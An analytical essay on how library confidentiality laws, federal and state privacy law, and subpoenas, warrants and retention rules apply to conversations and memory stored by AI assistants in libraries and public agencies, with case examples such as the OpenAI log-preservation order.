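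The scope of the exception should depend on what the vendor does with the patron's words. A vendor must receive a question to answer it, so that transfer is necessary in the ordinary sense. Storing a summary for the patron's next visit is less clearly necessary. The library could run the same assistant without memory, though simulations by Kaneko and colleagues suggest that patrons would find it noticeably less helpful. Training the vendor's next model on the conversation helps the vendor, but the library has no obvious need for it. The words "to the extent necessary" allow a New York court to treat these uses differently. Texas courts have less room to do so, because in Texas the library itself determines whether a disclosure is reasonably necessary.

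Connecticut and Maine also allow disclosure to a library's "agents". In law an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so the exception depends on whether the vendor counts as one. Daignault and colleagues ask whether the term might include AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision, but this is probably the wrong question.

Their concern about statistics is better founded. Many states let libraries release figures for "research and planning" once they have removed personal details. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, a model could still infer about half of the users' attributes from anonymised summaries. The experiment didn't test whether the model could infer names, but people can use details such as age, occupation and citizenship to work out a name, so a library shouldn't treat anonymised chat summaries as harmless statistics.

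### Records in a vendor's hands

Tennessee, Michigan, North Carolina and New Mexico protect information "retained by a library", and Arkansas protects what is retained "in a library". If a library's vendor stores a patron's memories, someone seeking them from the vendor could argue that the library does not retain them.

The strength of that argument probably depends on how much control the library has over the items. If the library can retrieve and delete them, the vendor holds them much as a warehouse holds a customer's boxes, and a court could easily decide that the library retains them. The argument is harder to make for copies that the vendor keeps for its own purposes and the library can't access. It is weakest for the inferred memory "probably not a citizen", which the vendor's software produced, the library never saw, and the patron never typed. Even Missouri's broad phrase, "retained,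 received or generated by a library", fits that memory awkwardly. Weber County's library mostly avoids this problem because it runs BrAIny on its own hardware.

Another weakness is that many statutes impose a duty of confidentiality only on libraries and their staff. Missouri is one of the few exceptions. It also forbids disclosure by any third party that keeps library records under contract, and a patron can sue, or complain to the attorney general within 180 days. The ban applies "notwithstanding" other laws to the contrary, which lawyers normally read as giving it priority over conflicting state laws. Daignault and colleagues instead read the phrase as letting laws like the Patriot Act, the 2001 surveillance statute, override the ban. A valid federal demand would prevail over the ban, but only because federal law overrides state law.

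Michigan reaches a similar result by defining a library's agent as anyone "lawfully performing services on behalf of a library under a written contract". Rhode Island makes it a crime to reveal certain borrowing records even if they are in a "remote computing service", a term that fits a vendor's cloud well. But the offence concerns borrowed films, recordings and similar items, so it wouldn't protect the patron's questions.

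Elsewhere, vendors remain a gap in confidentiality protection. The Southern Adirondack Library System, which won its 1997 case, now warns users that its disclosure policy doesn't apply to its vendors, which may collect search histories and internet addresses, and recommends reading each vendor's privacy statement. The gap will matter more as vendors add AI to products that libraries already use. *Protecting Privacy in Libraries as AI Adoption Accelerates* (Nasrulai, 2026) lists OverDrive, OCLC, EBSCO and Clarivate among the companies doing so. A library can close much of the gap by contract, but its patrons' protection then depends on the terms it negotiates.

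### Whether to amend the statutes

Daignault and colleagues propose changes state by state. They want legislators to mention AI in the laws, clarify terms such as "agent" and "research and planning", and cover vendors. They also want clear rules on written consent, so that a company can't claim a patron gave it by accepting the terms of service. For Florida, they suggest that an AI agent a library uses to collect fines should be classed as part of the library's staff, which would bring the agent under the privacy law.

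The practical argument against reopening a statute is that legislators may remove protections, though that risk depends on the legislature. In 2023 a Colorado appeals court held, in *Brookhart v. Reaman*, that the state's law also protected the identity of people who ask a library to remove a book. The legislature then amended the law to exclude those requests. New Hampshire gave parents access to all of their children's library records from January 2026, and Arkansas made a similar change in 2023. But Michigan amended its law in 2021 and still has one of the most detailed in the country, and Missouri's updated law has the vendor rule that most states lack.

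A law that names a technology becomes outdated when the technology does, and if a law lists what it protects, people can argue that anything missing from the list is unprotected. Oregon's trouble with email addresses is an example. South Dakota instead protects any information a library maintains that would identify a patron. That wording covers an assistant's memory without mentioning computers.

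The survey also overgeneralizes when it describes AI models as taking users' prompts back into their data, which happens only when the vendor trains on those prompts. A statute that regulated only training would not cover memory items, which a vendor can store for years without training on them.

If the law kept every conversation confidential, nobody outside the library could find out whether its assistant gives wrong answers about work permits. Louisiana's attorney general dealt with a similar conflict between confidentiality and public oversight by advising that complaints about internet use at public terminals are generally open to the public once the library removes details that identify the user.

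A short amendment looks safer than a long one. It could take the subject wording from Minnesota, the rule on combined information from New Mexico and the duty on vendors from Missouri. None of those provisions mentions AI.

### Federal agencies and the Privacy Act

Library statutes don't cover a benefits office or a tax agency. The main rule for federal agencies is the Privacy Act of 1974. It defines a record as any item of information about an individual that an agency maintains with a name, number or other identifier, so the item can concern a book, a question or a disability.

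Most of the Act's duties apply only to a "system of records", a group of records under an agency's control from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifier. Courts look at how the agency retrieves records in practice. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a database is not a system of records if the agency can search it by name but doesn't do so.

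An assistant with memory for signed-in users meets this test almost by design, because the software uses the account identifier to fetch a person's items whenever she starts a conversation. A conversation log might not meet it if staff only look up conversations by date or error code. An assistant that people use without signing in would not meet it either, as long as it has no other way to recognise them. America.gov could fall outside the test for that reason while it only gives information. If it starts to handle renewals and remembers who is renewing what, the agency in charge will probably have a system of records.

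The agency would then have to publish a notice in the Federal Register describing whom the system covers, what it holds and how the agency uses, stores and disposes of it. It could keep only information relevant and necessary to its lawful purpose. People could generally see their records and ask for corrections, so the patron could find the inferred memory "unemployed" and ask to have it removed. A company that operates the system for the agency under contract must also meet the Act's requirements, so the gap that library statutes leave for vendors is much smaller here.

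A further provision bars agencies from maintaining a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech, worship or protest, unless a statute or the person expressly authorises it, or the record is pertinent to, and within the scope of, an authorised law enforcement activity. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), the same appeals court applied this ban to a videotape of a meeting with agency employees, even though the tape was not part of a system of records.

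Suppose a man asks a federal assistant how to get a permit for a demonstration in a national park, and the software stores "organising a protest against the pipeline". He has arguably authorised the record if he told the software to remember this, but not if the software inferred it. Agreeing to a general memory feature is a less clear case, and it is doubtful that a court would call it express authorisation of this entry. An agency that turns on inferred memory would risk keeping an unauthorised record whenever a user mentioned a church or a campaign. It would be safer to stop the software from storing such topics.

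The Act is weaker than a good library statute in other ways. It protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so the patron who needs to renew a work permit would have no rights under it. An agency can share records for a published "routine use" that is compatible with the reason it collected them, and this exception can be read as broadly as "proper operation". It can also give records to another agency for law enforcement, without a court order, if the head of that agency asks in writing. The Supreme Court ruled in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that the Act allows no damages for emotional distress, so someone humiliated by a leaked memory would have to prove a financial loss to recover damages.

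### What state agencies lack

The Act's rules on systems of records don't bind state or local agencies, and the newer state privacy laws mostly don't either. Nasrulai, in *The Freedom to Inquire*, counts 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws, which typically apply only to large for-profit businesses. The remaining protections are laws on particular subjects, such as tax and health, and exemptions in public-records laws. Oregon's exemption for personal information, for instance, covers all of the state's public bodies, but an agency can usually choose not to use it.

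Some states have general rules for agencies. Massachusetts's Fair Information Practices Act, passed in 1975, covers personal data held by state agencies and their contractors. It would probably apply if a caseworker's assistant stored a fact about a client. Ohio requires state agencies to adopt rules on access to confidential personal information. The State Library's rule must name the laws that make its information confidential. That rule, *Confidentiality statutes* (Ohio Administrative Code, 2021), lists only the library statute.

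A person who tells a state job centre's assistant that she lost her last job because of depression may have less protection than if she had asked a library's assistant for a book about depression. The job centre isn't a library, and federal health-privacy rules wouldn't normally cover it because they generally apply to health insurers and health-care providers.

### A British comparison

British law distinguishes much less between a library and a job centre. The UK General Data Protection Regulation covers information relating to an identifiable living person, whichever public body holds it. The memories "needs large print", "considering bankruptcy" and the mistaken "unemployed" are all personal data. The public body must not keep them longer than it needs to, and a supplier that processes them on its behalf must follow its documented instructions. People can ask for a copy of their data,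 which in principle includes inferred memories. These duties would apply to any memory in GOV.UK Chat.

In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 relaxes several of these duties where they would hinder the prevention or detection of crime, so a council with a lawful basis can give police a library user's record without a court order. In New Mexico, the police would need either a court order or the user's written consent.

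## Subpoenas, warrants and court orders for library records and AI conversations

Even when state law fully protects a patron's memory items, someone with the right court order or subpoena can obtain them. How much this should worry the patron depends on who has to sign the order or subpoena and whether anyone can contest it before the records are released.

### What each kind of demand requires

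| Demand | What the requester must show | Who approves it | Does the person concerned hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena in a lawsuit or grand jury investigation | Relevance to the case | A lawyer or prosecutor; a judge only if the recipient objects | Often in a lawsuit, rarely in a criminal investigation |
| Administrative subpoena | Relevance to the agency's lawful work | An official of the same agency; a judge only if the agency has to enforce it | Usually only if the recipient tells her |
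| Search warrant | Probable cause, and a precise description of what the police want | A judge, beforehand | Yes if police search her home; if they serve it on a company, usually only if the company tells her |
| National security letter | An FBI certificate that the records matter to a terrorism or espionage investigation | A senior FBI official, with no judge | Usually not, because the FBI can forbid the recipient to mention it |
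| Preservation order | A risk that evidence for a lawsuit will disappear | A judge | Not individually |

Probable cause means facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place or account. Relevance is a much lower standard, and a judge considers it only if the recipient objects, so a library that doesn't object is in effect deciding for itself that the records are relevant.

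Administrative subpoenas cause the most confusion because they look like court documents. The recipient can decline to comply and wait for the agency to go to a judge. In 2010, a New York City high school for recent immigrants received a subpoena for student records that only an immigration agent had signed. A lawyer advised the school to refuse, but the city's education department told it to comply. A library patron who has asked about renewing her work permit could be affected by whether the person who opens the library's mail can tell an administrative subpoena from a court order.

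A national security letter lets the FBI obtain names, addresses and billing records but not the text of messages. It could help the FBI learn whose account a question came from, but not what else that person asked. A preservation order only stops the holder from deleting records, and the other side needs a further ruling before it can read them.

### Requests without papers

In 1970, US Internal Revenue Service agents investigating homemade bombs asked public libraries in Milwaukee and Atlanta who had been reading about explosives. They had no subpoena or court order, and the Milwaukee library refused at first. It let them see its loan records after they returned with an opinion from the city attorney that these were covered by public records law, which was meant to let citizens monitor officials.

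The American Library Association responded with advice that College & Research Libraries News' *ALA Executive Board Warns Against Access to Circulation Lists* prints in full. It advised each library to formally adopt a policy that its circulation records are confidential, to tell staff to release them only under a legally authorised process, order or subpoena, and to resist even a subpoena until a court has found good cause. The last step is the most demanding, since it means hiring a lawyer to fight a subpoena that appears valid. The association objected that the government was turning loan records into "suspect lists", a phrase that also fits many later demands.

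Unlike advice, statutes could overrule a city attorney. States began to pass library confidentiality laws in 1973, according to PEN American Center (2004), a writers' organisation.

In the FBI's Library Awareness Program, which became public in the late 1980s, agents mostly questioned library staff instead of seeking records. They visited scientific and technical libraries, chiefly around New York, and asked what readers from hostile countries were consulting. According to PEN, they also took an interest in people with foreign-sounding names or accents, and often approached junior employees without a warrant and intimidated them. The FBI did have a reason, since its own study described Soviet intelligence officers recruiting librarians and students to reach a technical database closed to Soviet nationals. But the reading matter was unclassified, and the American Library Association condemned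 the programme in 1988. Nobody outside the FBI knows exactly when the programme began or which libraries it covered, because a freedom-of-information lawsuit over the files only partly succeeded.

A confidentiality statute offers little protection when an agent asks a clerk what she has noticed. If a library's AI assistant has memory, it already holds a dated, written record of the information agents had to coax out of clerks.

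### Whatcom County and the bookshops

In June 2004 an FBI agent visited a small branch of the Whatcom County library system in Washington State and asked who had borrowed a biography of Osama bin Laden. A reader had found a handwritten note in the book's margin saying, in effect, that hostility towards America was a religious duty. The note closely resembled something bin Laden had said in a published interview. The library declined to answer without a subpoena or court order. A grand jury then subpoenaed the names and addresses of everyone who had borrowed the book since November 2001. The library's board voted to ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, and the government withdrew it in July.

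No court ruled in Whatcom, so it sets no precedent, but it is evidence of how agencies behave when a library prepares to fight. The nearest precedents involve bookshops. In 1998 Kenneth Starr, who was investigating President Clinton, subpoenaed two Washington bookshops for records of Monica Lewinsky's purchases. A federal judge held that Starr would have to show a compelling need for the records and a sufficient connection between them and the investigation. Lewinsky then agreed to release the records, so the judge never had to apply the test.

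In Denver, police found two books on making methamphetamine in a suspect's home, along with a mailing envelope from the Tattered Cover bookshop. They got a warrant to find out whether the shop had sold him the books. The Colorado Supreme Court quashed the warrant after a two-year fight, and it later emerged that the envelope had held a book on Japanese calligraphy. The justices held that before police carry out such a search, a court must hear the bookseller and be satisfied that the police really need the records.

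PEN describes several more demands before September 2001, including one asking Amazon to identify everyone in north-eastern Ohio who had bought two audio CDs. In every case it describes, the authorities gave up or a court stopped them. But Milwaukee's library had complied, and known cases mostly involve recipients who resisted, because a shop or library that quietly complied had no reason to tell anyone.

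### The letter to Library Connection

In July 2005 the FBI served a national security letter on Library Connection, a cooperative that ran computer systems for more than two dozen Connecticut libraries. The FBI wanted to know who had used a particular internet address during 45 minutes one day that February. According to the cooperative's director, George Christian, nobody could by then work out who had been at the library's computers. The letter forbade him to tell anyone about it except those he needed in order to comply.

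Christian and three colleagues sued as "John Doe" with the American Civil Liberties Union. A federal judge ruled against the gag in September 2005, but it stayed in force while the government appealed. Congress was then debating whether to renew the Patriot Act, which had widened the FBI's power to send these letters, and the gag kept the four librarians from testifying about their experience. The government dropped the gag in April 2006, a month after Congress had voted for renewal, and soon afterwards dropped the demand as well. The FBI said that the suspected threat had proved to be without merit, and that the delay might have been dangerous in a more serious case.

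Gag orders make the history of national security letters hard to assess, because the public record includes only the letters that somebody challenged. The rules have improved somewhat, since recipients can now ask a court to review a gag and the FBI has to reconsider it at set points. The 2006 renewal of the Patriot Act also stated that offering patrons internet access doesn't by itself make a library a communications provider subject to these letters. It is unsettled whether an assistant with accounts and stored conversations goes beyond internet access.

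The FBI sent its letter to the cooperative that ran the network, not to the library where the computers stood. With an AI assistant, the vendor is in the cooperative's position.

### The order that stopped deletion at OpenAI

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, in a case the court has combined with others. The newspapers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The evidence was in users' conversations, some of which OpenAI was routinely deleting. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan note in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and ones that privacy laws required it to erase. Days later the judge refused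 to narrow the order because she thought it too early to weigh the burden.

District Judge Sidney Stein also refused in June to narrow the order to preserve user data. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of some users, but the order also covered people who deleted a conversation about bankruptcy for ordinary reasons.

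Coverage depended on the type of account, as the company explained in OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025):

- The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and also the API, the interface through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models.
- It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities.
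- It had no effect on API customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores prompts or replies.

Enterprise customers were exempt from the preservation order because the judge clarified at a hearing that she had not meant to include them, but another judge could decide differently. The order did not affect zero-retention customers because there were no stored conversations to preserve.

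On 9 October 2025 Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep data from accounts that the newspapers have flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to vanish within 30 days, may therefore still exist.

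### Who got to read the logs

In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so it consisted of chats that OpenAI had already kept before the preservation order.

OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that handing over the whole sample would be one of the largest court-ordered transfers of private personal information in American history. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied Judge Wang: a sample of 20 million instead of tens of billions, the removal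 of identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the newspapers may use the material. Judge Stein added that ChatGPT users, unlike people whose phones the government taps, had given their words to the company voluntarily.

The protective order is probably the most important safeguard, because an anonymised conversation, like an anonymised summary, can still reveal a good deal about the person who typed it.

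In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from the period before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and hidden its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). As of early November, the court had not ruled on the main copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

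A second group of lawsuits may make the conversations of named users public. In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and OpenAI asked the federal court in California to keep the killer's ChatGPT logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons, and ordered the release of the rest on 8 December. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy.

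In both disputes the vendor was the defendant. No investigator suspected the millions of people whose chats went into the sample, and none of them had a lawyer in court. A library's patrons could be in the same position if somebody sued the library's vendor over a matter unrelated to libraries.

### How police obtain conversations

Police can obtain a chatbot conversation in several ways, and the simplest is to ask the suspect to unlock a phone. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Washington Post that most people agree, although they generally have the right to refuse. An officer who opens the app can read old chats and, if the app has one, the memory page.

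The AI company is the other main source of conversations. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) described the first publicly known federal warrant to OpenAI, which came from an investigation of child abuse websites. An undercover agent was chatting online with the sites' administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted some of his prompts. The agent then got a warrant for information about whoever had entered those prompts, including that person's other conversations. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant.

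Such demands are still few but growing fast. The table combines data from OpenAI's twice-yearly report, *Government requests for user data*, with the latest figures from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

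Authorities can usually get account details, such as a name, email address or payment record, by subpoena. Content means what the person and the assistant wrote. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of the 75 requests and granted one of the ten emergency requests. These numbers are small for a company whose users make up more than a tenth of the world's population.

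They also don't count chats that police read on a suspect's phone, or demands in civil lawsuits. The Washington Post review, excerpted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), found chatbot logs in only 12 court cases over two years, but neither police nor civil litigants have to show a court everything they obtain.

A vendor can also go to the police without being asked. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of danger, and if a human reviewer finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company reports the user. It declined to tell the Post how often it does this. A library might well not know whether its vendor does something similar unless the contract covers it.

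Users may not always learn of a legal demand for their data. In its report on government requests, Anthropic promises to notify users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything in a civil case, where notice is legal and appropriate. Both companies promise notice to their own users, so if a library holds the account and patrons use it, the notice may go to the library, which would then have to work out which patron to tell.

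In *United States v. Kim*, a securities-fraud case in Manhattan, the defendant could contest a warrant for his ChatGPT records before OpenAI responded because his lawyers had learned of it. They asked the court to stop prosecutors from getting the records because he had used the chatbot for research on his defence. Inner City Press (2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI to hold back its response until she had decided. She then let the warrant stand, but allowed him to argue later that particular items were privileged, meaning that the law shields them from use as evidence.

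Kim is unlikely to win on privilege. In February 2026 another Manhattan judge ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer. A patron who asks a library's assistant about bankruptcy is in the same position. A state's confidentiality law may limit what the library can disclose, but it doesn't make her questions privileged.

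### Whether the police need a warrant

Investigators have mostly sought warrants for content, but no higher court has ruled that they must. The argument for requiring warrants rests on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute about messages that service providers hold.

Under the long-standing third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company generally can't object when the government gets it from that company. On that view, a person who types a question into a vendor's system has given up her privacy in it. Courts have been narrowing the doctrine. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant for emails stored with a provider, and the Supreme Court required one in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for long-term records of a mobile phone's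 location.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had used a geofence warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene. The Court held by six votes to three that demanding this data was a search, even though the data covered a short period and was held by a technology company, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. It left open whether the warrant had been reasonable. The majority compared a user's location history to "a personal journal" and to the emails, documents and calendars that people regard as their own wherever they are stored.

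A chat history fits that comparison better than a location history does, as Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) point out in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*. They warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because it concerned location and does not mention AI. They would base the argument on *Warshak*, since a prompt, like an email, is text that someone wrote and entrusted to a provider. *Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states.

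Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* offers a reasonable counterargument. It suggests that consumer chatbots probably fall outside the protection for email, partly because companies train on the chats and warn users that reviewers may read them. It also cites the order to produce OpenAI's logs, but that seems weak support, since a judge who lets one party in a lawsuit see another's documents isn't deciding what police may do. The point about training and reviewers is stronger, and it gives a library a reason to refuse training and human review in its contract.

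The design of the service may also affect how well the law protects its users. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports a panel of lawyers' warning that users could have a weaker claim to privacy when several companies handle their data, for instance through plug-ins. A library assistant might involve a vendor, a separate model supplier and a third company's memory software. A person who uses a government agency's own assistant has given her words directly to the government, so another department may not need a warrant to get them.

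The Stored Communications Act generally requires a warrant for the content of stored messages, but it is not clear that the Act covers AI conversations. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does cover them. She points out that courts have treated traffic between a person and a website as communication for more than 20 years, although only a computer is at the other end. The application for the OpenAI warrant also cited the Act, though she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

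Judge Corley's December ruling points the other way, finding that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling came in a dispute over sealing court papers and depended on what one company had shown, so it doesn't decide what police must do. But it is recent and comes from a federal court in the district where much of the AI industry has its offices. If other judges follow it, the effect could be larger on civil cases than on criminal ones, because the Act also restricts what a provider may hand over in response to a private party's subpoena, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) discusses. Where the Act applies, a creditor's lawyer generally has to demand chats from the patron herself, but otherwise the lawyer could demand them directly from the vendor.

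Until the courts settle this, patrons' protection depends heavily on the policy of the vendor their library chooses. OpenAI discloses content to police only under a warrant or its equivalent, according to Pfefferkorn, while xAI's policy mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

### Demands for everyone who asked

A warrant for one suspect's account is a targeted demand. In a reverse demand, investigators start with a topic and try to find out who was interested in it, as Treasury agents did in 1970 and the FBI did in Whatcom County. The modern forms are geofence warrants and warrants to identify everyone who searched for certain words.

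Pfefferkorn expects reverse demands for prompts, which seek the users who entered a given prompt, although OpenAI's policy requires a demand to clearly identify the account. Some courts have been wary of reverse demands. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. Colorado's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a warrant for search histories must be especially precise, because searching for information is a form of free expression.

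Memory would make reverse demands easier to carry out. A library that keeps only loan records can identify who borrowed a particular title. If it also keeps indexed summaries of conversations, its software can find everyone who asked about a subject, even if they never used the words in the warrant. An investigator could use an index built to help patrons, such as a man with failing eyesight, to compile a list of people who seem interested in explosives.

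### "What is not kept cannot be demanded"

Librarians can avoid having to disclose a record by destroying it before anyone asks for it. A subpoena or warrant can compel a record holder to hand over what it has, but doesn't normally require it to have kept anything. After the Patriot Act passed in 2001, some libraries erased the records of their public computers every evening. A Justice Department spokesman acknowledged that destroying records before any subpoena was legal.

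Later events support the idea. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, until Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them, which no court case had achieved. In 2025, a court order covered millions of people's deleted ChatGPT chats but did not reach those of OpenAI's zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had not kept them.

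Still, the argument assumes that the institution controls every copy, that deletion comes before the demand, and that no law requires keeping the record.

A library that kept its records on cards in a drawer controlled more or less every copy. With an AI assistant, the vendor may hold the log and several derived copies, and the patron's phone may also show the conversation. Suppose a library promised patrons deletion within 30 days and used a vendor that built on OpenAI's ordinary API. From May to September 2025 that promise would have been false, and the library would have had no say because it wasn't a party to the lawsuit. A zero-retention agreement with the model's supplier solves only part of the problem, because whoever stores an assistant's memory items can still be subpoenaed. Running the system in house, as Weber County does, gives the library control of nearly every copy again.

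Once a subpoena arrives, deleting what it covers is unlawful. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime, even if the investigation hasn't started yet. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government agency seeking a warrant can also require a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and for another 90 on request. The May 2025 order went further by covering future conversations.

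A short, fixed retention schedule limits reasonably well what a legal demand can reach. If an assistant keeps logs for 30 days, a demand on any given day reaches about a twelfth of what it would under GOV.UK Chat's 12-month rule, assuming steady use. Deletion under a schedule the library adopted years earlier is also easy to defend, unlike a purge on the day an agent telephones. But the benefit is lost if the logs expire and the assistant's memory does not. An officer who came in December could still obtain a note such as "renewing a work permit" that the assistant saved in March.

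The law does not require keeping most of what patrons type into an AI assistant, but it does require keeping staff conversations about official business. For example, if a city purchasing officer discusses snow-clearing criteria with an assistant, public-records law sets how long the city must keep the exchange. An institution that protected patrons by deleting conversations promptly would break the law if it applied the same rule to staff accounts. A legal hold also overrides any deletion schedule.

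Even where all three conditions hold, deleting records can lead investigators to demand information about more people. The FBI could no longer learn who had used a Connecticut library's computer, so it asked about everyone connected with the IP address.

### When investigators have good reason to ask

The Treasury agents were looking for people who made bombs, and the agent in Maine was looking for a man who ran child abuse websites. It isn't obvious that a public institution should make such requests impossible to fulfill. The American Library Association's 1970 advice left the final decision to a court that had found good cause. Deleting records blocks speculative searches, but it also leaves a library with nothing to hand over when a court finds good cause.

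Reading is weak evidence, because nearly everyone who borrows a book about explosives or bin Laden is harmless. The Tattered Cover envelope illustrates how little such records tend to prove. Where investigators had strong grounds, as in Maine, they already had a suspect and other evidence against him. No one has ever required reference librarians to record people's questions in case the police need them later.

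Tumbler Ridge is a harder case, because the conversations do seem to have been a warning. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the killings, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not having alerted the police. Keeping more records wouldn't have changed that, because the company already had the record and the failure was in how it responded. A library could make an exception for credible threats, with a named employee deciding whether to keep and report a conversation. But to find the threats, staff or software would have to examine every patron's questions, which is close to what the FBI asked of clerks under the Library Awareness Program. An exception limited to threats that a staff member happens to see, or that another patron reports, would catch fewer but intrude much less on patrons' privacy.

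The lawsuits that followed are a better argument for keeping records. The families need the logs to show what ChatGPT told the killer, and without them OpenAI's account would be hard to challenge. Similarly, the patron who asked about her work permit might miss a deadline because the library's assistant gave her the wrong form, and she couldn't prove the mistake if the library had deleted the conversation. She could save her own copy before the library's expires. That would preserve her evidence and leave nothing on the library's servers, but an opponent in a lawsuit could then demand the copy from her.

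## When an assistant's memory is a public record

The purchasing officer was doing the city's business when he worked on the snow-clearing criteria with the assistant, so the city can't delete his conversation as freely as a library can delete a patron's questions. The bidder who lost by six points is entitled to ask how the city chose the criteria. Legislators had paper in mind when they wrote the rules that decide whether the city had to keep the officer's conversation, or the entry "values local experience" that the software made from it. Archivists have only recently begun to apply those rules to AI, and they don't agree on how.

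### Why officials must keep records

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, policies and essential transactions. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the purpose of these records is to let an official's successor carry on the work, let Congress scrutinise it, and protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. Those people include losing bidders. The law doesn't let officials destroy records whenever they like, because they might well destroy the ones that made them look bad.

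Nobody could keep every record, so archivists draw up retention schedules. They sort records by subject and purpose, set how long each kind must be kept, and name the event that starts that period, such as the end of a contract. When the period ends, the office may destroy the record unless it has historical value, in which case the office must offer it to an archive. A federal agency may not destroy a record until an approved schedule covers it.

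King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) shows how a schedule works for an assistant. King County, which includes Seattle, gives its employees these examples:

| What the employee used the assistant for | How long the record must last |
|---|---|
| Developing a contract, a budget or a policy | 6 years |
| Answering a resident's complaint, or writing interview questions | 3 years |
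| Preparing a press release, a work plan or an internal report | 2 years |
| Developing a strategic plan or a publication | Until the agency no longer needs it |
| Brainstorming, drafting and editing, reference material, duplicate copies | No set period |

The records in the last row are called transitory, and an employee can delete them when they have served their purpose.

Retention schedules are separate from the laws on records requests, which apply to whatever records exist when a request arrives. If the county could lawfully have deleted a brainstorming note on Monday but still has it when a journalist asks for it on Tuesday, it may have to release the note, and it can't delete the note until it has dealt with the request.

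### Three official answers

The National Archives sent its guidance to federal agencies on 21 August 2026. The guidance starts from the statutory definition, under which information is a federal record only if an agency made or received it in connection with public business and preserved it, or has reason to preserve it, as evidence of what the agency does or for the information in it. Using an AI platform therefore does not in itself create federal records. The agency has to consider whether officials relied on the text in a decision, circulated it, or put it into an agency system, and whether the agency controls it or needs it for legal or business reasons. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that a service such as ChatGPT merely holds on its own servers.

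In one of the memo's two examples, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper and leaves its history feature on in case she wants to look back. Her assignment then changes, and she never uses the answers or shows them to anyone, so they are probably not records. In the other, a security office suspects an employee of misusing the agency's AI platform and captures the log of his activity as evidence, which makes the log a record. Agencies have the main responsibility for these judgments.

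Even when AI material counts as a record, an agency may need to keep it only briefly. Under the government-wide schedules, a transitory record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation. The agency can destroy it as soon as it no longer needs it. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists.

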